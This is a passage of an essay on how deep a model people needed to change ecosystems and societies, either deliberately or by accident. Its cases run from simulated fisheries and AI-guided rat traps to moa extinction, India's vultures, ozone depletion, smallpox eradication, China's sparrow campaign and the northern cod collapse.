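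Boettiger does not claim to know how often this trap occurs outside simulations. It depends on the manager having too narrow a set of models, and he notes that real managers usually consider a broad range and don't choose among them by forecasting skill alone. Some fisheries have collapsed under scientific management, including the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland, but his simulations cannot show that a forecast trap was the cause. They do show that a model can be better in one respect, even over repeated tests, and still be worse for the manager's purpose.

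### Better rat recognition, fewer birds

A similar problem can arise with a machine that only has to recognise what is in front of it. Godsoe and Postlethwaite (2025) built a mathematical model of traps that use AI to identify and kill rats, to protect the weka, a bird native to New Zealand. In the model, the AI at first mistakes 70% of the rats that enter for weka and releases them, and it kills 1% of the weka that enter. There are still far fewer rats and slightly more weka than there would be without traps.

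If engineers improve the AI's recognition of rats, rat numbers fall further and weka numbers rise, until at some point both species go extinct. This happens because a trap needs time to reset after each kill. While rats are common, many traps are still resetting when a weka comes by. If rats keep the traps closed 80% of the time, for example, removing the rats makes a weka five times as likely to find a trap open, so five times as many die from the same 1% error rate. Weka populations are also much more sensitive than rat populations to small losses.

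As with the fisheries, this is a simulation, and nobody has shown that real traps would behave this way. A warden who counted the weka could remove the traps once rats became scarce. But an engineer who measured only how often the AI recognised rats would see steady improvement until the collapse. The engineer might have an excellent model of what a rat looks like and still not know the crucial fact that the rats were protecting the weka from the traps.

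### Learning a harvest rule by trial and error

Some policies use no forecasts. Boettiger suggests raising the catch slightly if the stock has grown and lowering it slightly otherwise. This rule is not optimal, but it works for a wide range of growth curves. Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) took the idea much further in *Pretty darn good control*, where they trained a small neural network by model-free reinforcement learning. The network's input was the current population sizes, its output was how heavily to fish, and its reward was based on the catch.

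The study used four simulated fisheries. The first had one species, and the other three had a predator and two competing prey species. One prey species was fished in the second fishery, and both were fished in the third and fourth. In the fourth, the growth rate of one prey species also fell by half over a century, to roughly represent climate change. Each run lasted 200 years unless a species nearly died out, which ended the run early and brought a penalty. Training took at most an hour on two commercial graphics processors.

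Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared the network with constant escapement and constant mortality, both tuned by simulation. With one species, the network learned constant escapement. With three species and one catch, all the policies did about equally well. The network did better than both rules only when there were two catches. With two catches, constant escapement, which is the best or nearly the best rule for one species, did worse than constant mortality.

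The predator explains much of this. Nobody was fishing for it, but most runs that ended early ended because it had nearly died out, presumably for lack of prey. The network had learned to fish less when predators became scarce, so that they could recover. Under the standard rules, the catch of each prey species depended only on that species, so part of the network's advantage came from having more information. A simple rule that also took account of the predator might have narrowed the gap.

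The network did well without a predictor of the fishery, but only because it could train on a simulator, which researchers had to write. In the simulator, it could repeatedly fish stocks to near-extinction without doing real harm. A real fishery can't be restarted, and a collapse may be permanent. The network was also given the exact size of every simulated population and could set fishing levels perfectly.

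Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied their parameters at random to check whether the result depended on them, and the network kept its advantage over constant escapement. But they trained a new network for each variation, so the check does not show that a network trained on one fishery can manage another. They think that a network for real fisheries would probably have to train on many different simulators, because any single one is wrong in ways that nobody knows in advance. People would then need the knowledge that the network does without in order to choose a range of simulators broad enough to include one that resembles the real fishery.

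## Large changes nobody aimed at

The simulated managers were trying to look after their fish, but many of the largest changes people have made to the natural world were by-products of other activities, such as getting food, treating sick cattle or refrigerating milk. Four cases are documented well enough to compare what people knew with what they changed.

### The moa

New Zealand had nine species of moa, all flightless and some gigantic, until Polynesian settlers arrived about 700 years ago and wiped them out by hunting the birds, eating their eggs and removing their habitat. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (Holdaway et al., 2014) estimates that the human population density never exceeded about one person per 100 square kilometres during the extinction.

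To get this figure, Holdaway's team first dated the beginning and end of the hunting. According to *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), a University of Otago press release, 93 radiocarbon dates on eggshell from early settlements showed that people began eating moa after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. Another 270 dates, on moa remains from other sites, put the extinction within about a decade of 1425. The team then started with 400 settlers and applied growth rates typical of other human populations. They estimated that there were fewer than 1,500 people at the peak of hunting and about 2,500 when the last moa died.

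The result depends heavily on how long moa survived. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 300 years after people arrived. At the growth rate Holdaway's figures imply, 400 settlers would have become about 60,000 after 300 years, which is still a small population for a country larger than the United Kingdom.

Moa lived long and had few offspring, and according to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa*, they had no experience of such an efficient predator. Hunters therefore didn't have to kill many each year to wipe them out. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, modelled six species and put the yearly harvest at 4 to 6% of the birds and 2.5 to 12% of the eggs. In their model, the moa survive only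 if people leave at least half the country unhunted and take just 1% of the birds a year.

The hunters presumably knew a great deal about finding moa, but they didn't need to know how fast the birds could replace their losses. They may well have noticed the decline, since moa disappeared from the eastern lowlands of the South Island within 70 to 80 years of the first hunts, about one long lifetime. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* finds traces of the early extinctions in Māori ancestral sayings. But noticing might not have helped, because a family that hunted less would have left more birds for its neighbours.

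There is strong evidence that people caused the moa's extinction. In *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, Allentoft, Heller and colleagues (2014) combined radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA from 281 moa and found no decline before people arrived. It is less clear how much hunting and habitat loss each contributed.

### Mammoths and the climate

It is much less certain that hunters also caused the extinctions of large animals on the continents. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived roughly the last 50,000 years. North America lost 38 genera of mostly large mammals at the end of the last ice age.

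In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy simulated human hunters spreading through North America. He assumed slow population growth and little hunting, yet most of the large herbivores died out. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the simulation correctly predicted the fate of 32 of 41 species. Predicting extinction for every species would also have scored well, because most of them did die out. In *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich 2001), Alroy says that the process took 1,000 years and that people did not realise what was happening until it was too late.

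A simpler simulation can test how plausible that is. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, starts with 100 people and 100,000 animals of about 700 kg each. The human population grows by at most 1% a year, and each person kills three animals every four years. The last animal dies after 514 years. Solving his equations year by year shows that about nine-tenths of the animals are still alive after 300 years, more than three-quarters after 400, and half after 480, so the remaining half disappears in the last 34 years.

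For most of the time, then, nobody would have seen much change in a lifetime. The final collapse takes only about a generation, and hunters could hardly have missed it. At the halfway point, they could still have stopped it by cutting the total kill by about 15% and keeping it at that level, although more than 5,000 people would have had to agree.

Surovell assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so his simulation is not evidence that it did. It does bear on one argument against hunting as the cause, that some animals seem to have vanished before people arrived. He drew 30 dated animal remains and 30 dated human sites from each simulated record. Early settlers were few and left little behind, so in more than half of the runs the animals appeared to have died out before people arrived, even though the two had coexisted for five centuries.

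Meltzer (2020), in *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna*, objects that archaeologists have found little evidence of people killing these animals, and that other species disappeared in the same period. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) found that declines in North America's large animals correlated with climate change and not with human population growth. Svenning and colleagues, however, argue that climate cannot explain why the losses fell so heavily on large animals, a pattern without parallel in the past 66 million years. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* adds evidence from the genomes of 139 surviving large species, 91% of which declined in population. The spread of humans fits the timing of these declines better than climate does.

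The worldwide pattern of extinctions seems to favour human causes, but the cause in North America remains unsettled. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a recent review, describes the relative roles of people and climate as still debated. The climate may have already weakened the herds, which would make the hunters' share of the effect smaller, so the moa are the better example of what a few people can do unaided.

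### Australia's rabbits

Settlers brought rabbits to Australia from 1788, but according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, these were domestic breeds and spread only locally. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported about two dozen rabbits from England and released them on his estate in Victoria so that he could hunt them as he had at home. The mild winters allowed them to breed all year round, and *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that there were millions within a decade. To reach that level, their numbers only had to roughly triple each year, since 24 × 3¹⁰ is about 1.4 million.

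*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves et al., 2022) tested this story with DNA. It found that the invasion did begin with one release, and traced the invaders' ancestry to the part of England where Austin was born. Descendants of other introductions survived in some places but had not spread. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they had wild ancestors. Their evidence for where the rabbits came from is strong, but their explanation for the rabbits' success is less secure, because Austin's release also differed from earlier ones in time and place, and nobody can repeat it with tame rabbits.

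Rabbits still cost Australian farming more than A$200 million a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*, which also counts 322 threatened species that rabbits affect, although many of those species face other threats too. Austin knew about shooting and the English countryside, and he got the game he wanted on his land.

Reducing the rabbits took more knowledge than releasing them. In the 1930s Australian researchers tried the myxoma virus, which is deadly to European rabbits, but their field releases failed. They had chosen very dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus between rabbits. The virus spread widely only after releases in wetter areas in 1950. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus then cut rabbit numbers by over 90%, but within two years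 milder strains had appeared and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

### India's vultures

Indian farmers used to leave dead cattle in the open for vultures, which could strip a cow in 40 minutes. Around 1994, after a patent had expired, cheap versions of the painkiller diclofenac reached the veterinary market. Farmers had good reason to use it, since it was harmless to cattle and people and worked in about 15 minutes, compared with about four hours for the leading alternative. But vultures that fed on a treated animal's carcass developed kidney failure and died within weeks.

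India may have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% of them died within a few years. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) recount in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* that people first suspected an unknown disease, pesticides or deliberate poisoning by Western countries. Researchers identified the drug as the cause only in 2004.

*Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines across the Indian subcontinent* (Green et al., 2004) calculates that lethal doses of the drug in only one in 760 to one in 130 carcasses would account for the decline. A vulture feeds many times a year, so small risks add up. Suppose it eats from a new carcass every three days and one carcass in 200 is lethal. Its chance of surviving a year, or 122 meals, is (199/200)¹²², or about 54%. After five years with no new births, 95% of the birds would be dead.

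Frank and Sudarshan studied how the loss of the vultures affected people. Carcasses now rotted in the open or in rivers, where they could pollute the water, and they fed dogs and rats, which spread disease. Nobody had counted vultures by district before the collapse, so they used maps of where the birds could live. They compared death rates before and after 1994 in districts with a lot of vulture habitat and districts with little.

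In 153 districts with complete records, death rates in the two groups moved in parallel until farmers adopted the drug, and then diverged. After allowing for separate trends in each state, Frank and Sudarshan estimate that the death rate in vulture districts rose by 0.48 per 1,000 people (4.7%) in 2000–2005, or about 104,000 additional deaths a year.

The size of this effect is much less certain than its cause. Frank and Sudarshan also tried a larger sample of up to 324 districts, some with gaps in their records. After similar adjustments for differences between states, the estimated rise was only 0.16 to 0.26 per 1,000 and no longer statistically significant. In towns it remained above 0.6 and significant, as expected if carcass dumps do the most harm where many people live nearby. Other evidence also suggests that the loss of vultures harmed health. Sales of rabies vaccine rose after 1996,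 and faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled in vulture districts relative to others. Losing the vultures probably killed many people, but the national total could be well below 104,000 a year.

India banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, two years after researchers found that it was killing vultures. Farmers kept using it, partly by giving animals doses meant for people. Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) reports that undercover checks still find banned drugs widely on sale and that vulture numbers remain very low. Even if the ban were perfectly enforced, vultures would recover slowly, because they do not breed until they are five and then lay only one or two eggs a year.

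### The ozone layer

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. They valued CFCs because they react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams too. People who used those spray cans helped damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, without needing to understand the atmosphere.

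Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out what happened next. Because CFCs are so stable, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go through a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom turns an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen, and can then repeat the process. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions remove it, so a few parts per billion of chlorine in the air can thin the ozone layer.

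Scientists used this chemistry to predict a gradual loss over many decades. Then *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone above the authors' Antarctic station had fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier level. Nobody had predicted a hole there, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions release chlorine from compounds that do not attack ozone. Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. The following year, a research aircraft flew into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rising sharply where ozone fell. That made it very hard to argue that winds alone had caused the hole. This case has the most complete causal evidence of the four, because researchers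 could study the reactions in the laboratory and measure their products in the air.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987, while the flights were still under way, so they acted on an incomplete model. They first agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs, and later to end both. They needed to know which chemicals carried chlorine to the stratosphere and which substitutes would do less harm, and they could hardly have learned this by trial and error, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. But they didn't need to predict the size of the hole. The UN-backed *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

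### What took the place of understanding

These changes were large largely because people repeated simple actions. Millions of people injected cattle or bought refrigerators, and the effects added up because they all went in the same direction. The moa hunters were few, but they kept hunting the birds for a century.

The rabbits that Austin released in Australia multiplied on their own, and they could already find food, dig burrows and escape predators in places they had never seen. If Alves and colleagues are right about their wild ancestry, these abilities explain why this introduction succeeded where so many had failed. Austin did not need a model of Australia because the rabbits already had the competence that invading a continent required.

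The loss of one species had much wider effects in other places too, as it did on the shore that Paine cleared of starfish. Diclofenac given to cattle killed the vultures that ate their carcasses, and dogs, rats and bacteria then did further damage. China's campaign against sparrows in the 1950s also caused wider harm, because the sparrows had been eating insects. New Zealand's giant eagle died out along with the moa it hunted.

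Delays in noticing a change or finding its cause keep people from stopping the damage, though they don't cause it. The ozone layer thinned for years before anybody measured the loss, and phosphorus built up in lakes long before people connected it with algae. India's vultures disappeared quickly and visibly, but it took a decade to find out why.

### The attempts that came to nothing

All four cases are famous because their effects were so large, so they can't be used to estimate how often a careless action has such effects. Farmers give cattle many drugs, and most have not wiped out a bird population. The mechanisms are also poor predictors of disaster. Repetition at scale is one example, since many products sell by the million without causing harm comparable to the damage to the ozone layer.

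Ecologists have at least tried to count the introduced species that never become pests. In *The Varying Success of Invaders*, Williamson and Fitter (1996) proposed the "tens rule". About one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. By one in ten they meant anything from 5 to 20%, so about one of every 1,000 imported species should become a pest, with a range from practically none to eight.

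Later evidence fits these figures poorly. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, reviewed six leading hypotheses about invasions and placed the tens rule among the less well supported. Among freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people moved between Europe and North America, about half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. At these rates, about 25 of every 100 introduced species spread, whereas the tens rule predicts one. The rates probably differ a great deal between groups of organisms. Colautti and colleagues (2004), who studied why some invaders do so well, by contrast describe the species that spread as a small subset of those that establish.

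Any such rate is also uncertain because failures often leave no record, and it depends on what one counts. The rabbit is one success if we count species, but Australia had many failed shipments before Austin's. In some settings, large effects are close to the norm. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* describes waves of extinction as people first reached islands across the Pacific. The most intense wave peaked around 1300, when birds were dying out at about 80 times the natural rate. The moa were part of that wave, so their extinction was not a rare exception among hundreds of harmless settlements.

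One sound example, such as the extinction of the moa, is enough to show that large effects are possible without a deep model, so selection bias does not matter for that question. A low success rate also does not protect a system from an agent that tries often. If each introduction has a 1% chance of a large effect, as the tens rule suggests for species already in the wild, then 100 independent introductions have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance.

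None of these people had chosen the outcome in advance, and causing a particular large change is harder than causing just any large change. Suppose that large effects come in 20 equally likely kinds and an agent wants one of them. If each attempt still has a 1% chance of causing a large effect, then on average the agent would need 2,000 attempts and would cause 19 other large changes first. Some of those might be irreversible or make the intended outcome impossible.

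The people in these cases got the meat, game, healthier cattle and cold food they wanted, but like the farmer beside the lake, they also changed a larger system that they were not trying to control. Someone who wanted to rid India of vultures in 1994 could have done it by selling farmers cheap diclofenac, but to choose that plan they would have needed to know what researchers discovered ten years later.

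## Deliberate interventions and the part models played

Governments and scientists have also changed complex systems on purpose, with results ranging from the end of smallpox to a famine made worse by killing sparrows. Social scientists have long argued about how much the planners need to know.

### Planning with too little knowledge

In a 1936 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton listed five sources of unanticipated consequences. People may not know something that matters, often because they have to act before they can find it out. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore its other consequences. They may feel bound by their values to act regardless of the results. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought this had happened to Marx's forecast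 of growing misery among workers, because the forecast encouraged them to organise.

A deeper model of the system would remove ignorance and some errors, but it would not help planners who don't consult it. If people react to forecasts, planners also need a model of those reactions.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody can assemble the knowledge needed to plan an economy. It is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which steamers will sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Prices let people coordinate without assembling this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing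 why the price rose. Each firm needs only a few numbers and a rough idea of its own business.

Hayek was responding to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of socialism with central planning. Hayek's argument applies most strongly to a planner who must allocate thousands of goods among people with different aims, because such a planner faces a huge variety of disturbances, in the terms of Ashby's law. It applies less strongly to an authority with one simple goal, such as ending a disease. Prices also reflect only what somebody pays for. The farmer beside the lake pays for fertiliser but not for the algae, so the price of fertiliser doesn't reflect the harm to the water.

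In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) considered what officials should do if they can't know enough. An official responsible for inflation could try to rank every social value, list every possible policy (including the abolition of prices) and calculate which does best. Or the official could aim to keep prices level, perhaps with one or two other goals, and compare a few policies close to the present one.

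*Succession of Comparisons (5b)* (2012), an online reprint of one section of the essay, contains Lindblom's reasons for preferring small steps. Officials know roughly what similar steps did in the past, and they don't have to predict the results of a large one. With each step they can test the prediction behind the previous one, and they can often correct a mistake quickly. They also only need to know how the options differ. Nobody has a theory of juvenile delinquency that covers schools, housing and policing, but an official can choose between two similar court procedures by looking at what happened after similar changes.

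In *Incrementalism*, Bendor judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up, but that his work did not lead to a thriving research programme on the alternative he proposed. One difficulty is that small steps are safe only if their effects are small and reversible, which they are not near the model lake's tipping point.

### Smallpox

Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, tested vaccination in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was. Country people believed that milkmaids who caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not get smallpox. Jenner gave a boy cowpox and then tried and failed to infect him with smallpox. His model was little more than this one pattern, and he was wrong to think that a single vaccination protected for life. Vaccination nevertheless greatly reduced smallpox in Europe decades before doctors accepted that germs cause disease.

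Eliminating smallpox everywhere required a better strategy. When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, it aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in the affected countries. Suppose a person with smallpox would infect five others in a population without immunity. If 80% of people are immune, each case leads to one more, and above 80%, outbreaks shrink. But coverage is never even, and an outbreak can continue in a neighbourhood that the vaccinators missed.

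In late 1966 the American doctor William Foege was short of smallpox vaccine in eastern Nigeria. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each outbreak. Transmission there stopped within months, before vaccinators had reached most of the population. The WHO campaign came to rely on the same method.

Suppose that half the population is already immune, so each case would infect 2.5 others. If a team prevents 70% of those infections, each case leads to 0.75 new ones. A thousand cases then shrink to fewer than 60 after ten rounds of infection and to about one after 24 rounds, or roughly a year. If the team prevents only half of the infections, each case leads to 1.25 new ones and the outbreak grows. The team doesn't need to know any of these numbers, because it can count the cases and search harder if they are still rising.

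The method depended on a few facts about the disease, all of which health workers knew:

- The virus had no animal reservoir. Once people stopped infecting each other, it had nowhere to survive.
- Cases were visible. Nearly everyone who spread the disease developed a distinctive rash, which villagers could recognise from a picture card.
- Immunity lasted. People who had recovered or recently received the vaccine were safe for years, so a team could finish with one village and move on.

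Other diseases show how much these facts mattered. Early in the twentieth century the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate yellow fever by controlling mosquitoes in cities. In the 1930s its researchers found that the virus also circulated among forest monkeys, which made eradication infeasible. Polio has no animal reservoir, but most people who catch it have no symptoms, so a team that follows only visible cases misses most of the spread.

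The campaign managed without much other knowledge. For example, virologists had discovered in 1939 that the vaccine virus was no longer cowpox, and nobody knew where it had come from. But health workers did need to know a lot about people, including where travellers went and which families might hide a case. In India, over 100,000 health workers searched house to house. Much of what they learned was local knowledge of the kind Hayek described, but they used it for a single goal that a central organisation had set.

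The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Eradication removed the need for ongoing regulation, because a virus with no hosts left does not come back by itself. If the campaign had aimed only to keep smallpox at a low level, people would still have to search for cases and vaccinate today.

### Releasing insects to control insects

Biological pest control, in which people release a pest's natural enemies, has been tried often enough to estimate how frequently partial knowledge is sufficient. The smallpox campaign is a single case, so it cannot provide such an estimate. A global database lists 6,158 deliberate introductions of insects against other insects in 148 countries up to 2010. The introduced insect established a permanent population in 2,007 cases (33%), and in 620 cases (10% of all introductions) it also helped bring the pest under satisfactory control.

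These percentages are approximate. The compilers suspect that scientists report successes more readily than failures, and that some pests that seemed to be under control later recovered. But they also counted introductions with unknown results as failures. A separate catalogue of releases of fungi, viruses, nematodes and similar organisms covers 119 programmes with known results. The organism established itself in 71% of them and controlled the pest in about half of those, or 36% overall. Part of the difference from 10% is probably because the 36% figure leaves out programmes with unknown results.

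Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. The insect introductions targeted 588 pests, with an average of about ten attempts per pest. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts per pest would control about two-thirds of the pests, but the introductions controlled only 172, or 29%. This is partly because some pests received far more attempts than others, and because an insect that had worked in one country was often a good choice for the next. Attempts can also fail together because they share a mistake, such as choosing insects that cannot tolerate the local climate.

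Knowledge of the particular species seems to have helped. In the 1950s and 1960s practitioners released many insects after little study of what they ate or where they could live, and few of the releases succeeded. From the 1970s they studied the insects more closely. The share of introductions that led to permanent populations rose each decade, passing half in the 1990s, and the share that controlled the pest rose too. Research may not explain all of the improvement, since governments also began to require safety tests, which would have prevented some hopeless releases. A turn to general theory in the 1940s had brought no such improvement.

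The first famous success was against the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was ruining Californian citrus groves in the 1880s. The entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia, where the pest came from, and found a ladybird that eats almost nothing else. Growers released its descendants in 1889, and the ladybirds had the pest under control within about two years. Like Austin's rabbits, the ladybird could find its food without help, but its narrow diet gave it few ways to affect anything else.

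The cane toad eats almost any animal that fits in its mouth. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry imported about a hundred from Hawaii to control beetles whose grubs eat the roots of sugar cane. Reports from Puerto Rico had credited the toad with reducing similar pests there. But in Queensland the grubs lived underground and the adult beetles fed high on the plants, where toads could rarely reach them. The toads did not control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia, and their poison killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them, including quolls and large lizards.

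Predicting every effect of the toad on Australia would have required a very deep model, but a simple test with cane and beetles in a cage would have shown that toads would not control the beetles. The scientists made the error that Merton described, of assuming that what had worked before would work again.

### The campaign against sparrows

In 1955 Chinese farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he added the birds to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. When the campaign began in 1958, millions of people destroyed nests, broke eggs and beat pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they fell from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. The campaign had a large effect and met its immediate target, the near-disappearance of sparrows from China, but its purpose was to increase the harvest.

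Adult sparrows eat grain, but in spring and summer they also eat insects, which make up as much as 70 to 80% of the diet of their young. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the loss of the birds affected crops. Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, so the researchers estimated how well each county suited them from modern sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation. Frank and Sudarshan had used a similar method for Indian vultures, which also lacked counts. The harvest figures come from histories that local committees compiled in the 1990s, when officials no longer had a reason to exaggerate.

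They then compared how harvests in 610 rural counties changed after the campaign began. Some of these counties suited sparrows much better than others. For each standard deviation increase in a county's suitability for sparrows, rice output fell by an additional 5.3% in 1958–61 and wheat output by an additional 8.7%. Harvests in the more suitable counties showed no sign of falling behind before 1958. Output of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose more in the suitable counties once the government let farmers grow them for themselves. That fits insect damage better than drought.

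Frank and colleagues calculate from these results that killing the sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop output during the Great Famine of 1959–61, and nearly two million deaths. Estimates of the famine's total deaths range from 16.5 to 45 million, so killing the sparrows would account for between 4 and 12% of them.

Frank and colleagues had to infer the role of insects, because there are no systematic records of outbreaks. The campaign also coincided with the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industry and collective farming that damaged harvests in other ways. They found similar effects after allowing for several of its policies, including steel production, but no comparison of counties can exclude all of them. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and the result for wheat is not statistically significant in one version of the analysis that divides counties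 into just two groups. The claim that the campaign reduced harvests seems well supported, but the national totals are more speculative.

The government also appears to have relied on its mistaken model when it collected grain. It raised its demands more in the counties that suited sparrows, apparently because it expected the largest gains there. People in those counties had to hand over a larger share of their reduced harvests.

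VoxDev, a website on development economics, attributes the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate second-order effects. The government failed to anticipate them, although Chinese biologists did. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that the Prussian king Frederick the Great had tried to exterminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import new birds. The knowledge the government lacked was close at hand and easy to understand. Hayek would have expected the central planner to go wrong, but here the people on the spot supplied the incomplete evidence that misled, since farmers could easily see sparrows eating grain.

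Feedback eventually led Mao to end the campaign against sparrows. By the end of 1959 insects were stripping trees in the cities, and the Academy sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. By then few sparrows were left, and harvests in the affected counties did not recover until about 1964. A trial in a few counties might have revealed the problem with far less damage, although sparrows flying in from neighbouring counties could have hidden part of the effect. Frank and colleagues note that after 1978 China's leaders moved away from mass campaigns and towards gradual policy experiments, much as Lindblom recommended.

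### The northern cod

After Canada took control of waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in 1977, government scientists used mathematical models to make yearly estimates of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador. The quotas were supposed to take roughly a fifth of the stock. The government still had to close the fishery in July 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work, and the moratorium lasted until 2024.

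*Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) tested whether six Canadian cod populations collapsed because the environment changed and fewer young cod survived. It found no drop in the number of young fish joining the stocks from the generations that should have been spawning at the time of the collapse, and the test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) reports that the death rate from fishing rose as the populations shrank, and attributes their decline to this increase. Some other scientists have given unusually cold water a larger role.

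The death rate may have risen because boats could still find the cod as the stock declined, which made the fish more vulnerable. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996), the fish gathered in a small, fairly constant number of dense groups, which fish from the surrounding areas joined. Catches per boat therefore remained high, and scientists who used them to measure the stock overestimated it.

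As a simplified example, suppose managers follow a sensible rule and set the quota at 20% of their estimate of the stock. They think the catch per boat is proportional to the stock, but it varies with the fifth root of the stock.

| Actual stock | Estimated stock | Quota | Share of the actual stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 87 | 17 | 35% |
| 25 | 76 | 15 | 61% |
| 10 | 63 | 13 | More than every fish |

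The managers intend negative feedback, with smaller quotas when there are fewer fish, and they do lower the quota every time. But their estimate falls much more slowly than the stock, so they catch a growing share of the remaining fish and speed up the collapse. Their policy is reasonable but they misunderstand what their measurements mean, unlike in the forecast trap in Boettiger's simulations, where the forecasts were accurate and the policy was still bad.

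The scientists also had surveys from research ships, which do not depend on where fishing boats choose to go. By 1989 they had realised that the stock was much smaller than they had thought, and that meeting the target would require a quota of about 125,000 tons. The government set it at 235,000. Earlier optimistic forecasts had encouraged people to invest in boats and processing plants, which made deep cuts harder to accept. The models were therefore not the only cause of the last years of overfishing.

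A fishery without models would not necessarily have done better. Foreign fleets had already severely depleted the same stock in the 1960s and 1970s. But managers who relied on the models did worse than they would have by being cautious, because they had a precise target and no good reason to stay well below it. A lower target would have left room for error. Managers can also close large areas to fishing, so that boats cannot reach most of the fish even if estimates of their number are badly wrong. But they then need to know other things, especially how far cod move, since a closed area protects little if the fish regularly swim out of it.

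The National Academies' *Review of Northeast Fishery Stock Assessments* (1998), which covered fish stocks further south, concluded that effective management has to account for the feedback between assessing a stock and managing it. Some fisheries scientists have gone further, proposing that managers follow simple rules based directly on data. They would reserve complex models for testing those rules in advance, including how well the rules work if the data are misleading.

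### What the models had to get right

For each of these interventions, the decisive fact fits in a single line.

| Intervention | Decisive fact | Who knew it in time | Reversing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | The virus infects only people | The campaign | Easy: a team could return to a missed outbreak |
| Yellow fever | Monkeys carry the virus | Nobody | Easy: the campaign could change its aim |
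| Cane toad | The beetles are out of reach | Nobody, for lack of a test | Impossible so far |
| Sparrows | They feed insects to their young | Biologists, but not the government | Took several years |
| Northern cod | Catches stay high as the stock shrinks | Scientists, but too late | Took decades |

The successful models were not generally deeper than the failed ones. The cod scientists knew far more about their fish than Jenner knew about smallpox. A model had to include any way the action could defeat its own purpose, such as a reservoir where the virus could survive or the insects in the sparrow's diet, and it had to connect the available measurements to what the planners cared about. Details that would not change the choice of action, like the origin of the vaccine virus, could be missing or wrong.

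A shallow model can be sufficient even when nobody can tell beforehand that it is. In 1915 doctors did not know that monkeys carried yellow fever, and nothing indicated that this was the one gap in their knowledge that mattered. The campaign to eradicate the disease failed, as did those against yaws and malaria, so smallpox is the exception among the early attempts. In pest control, only about one in ten introductions by specialists achieved its aim.

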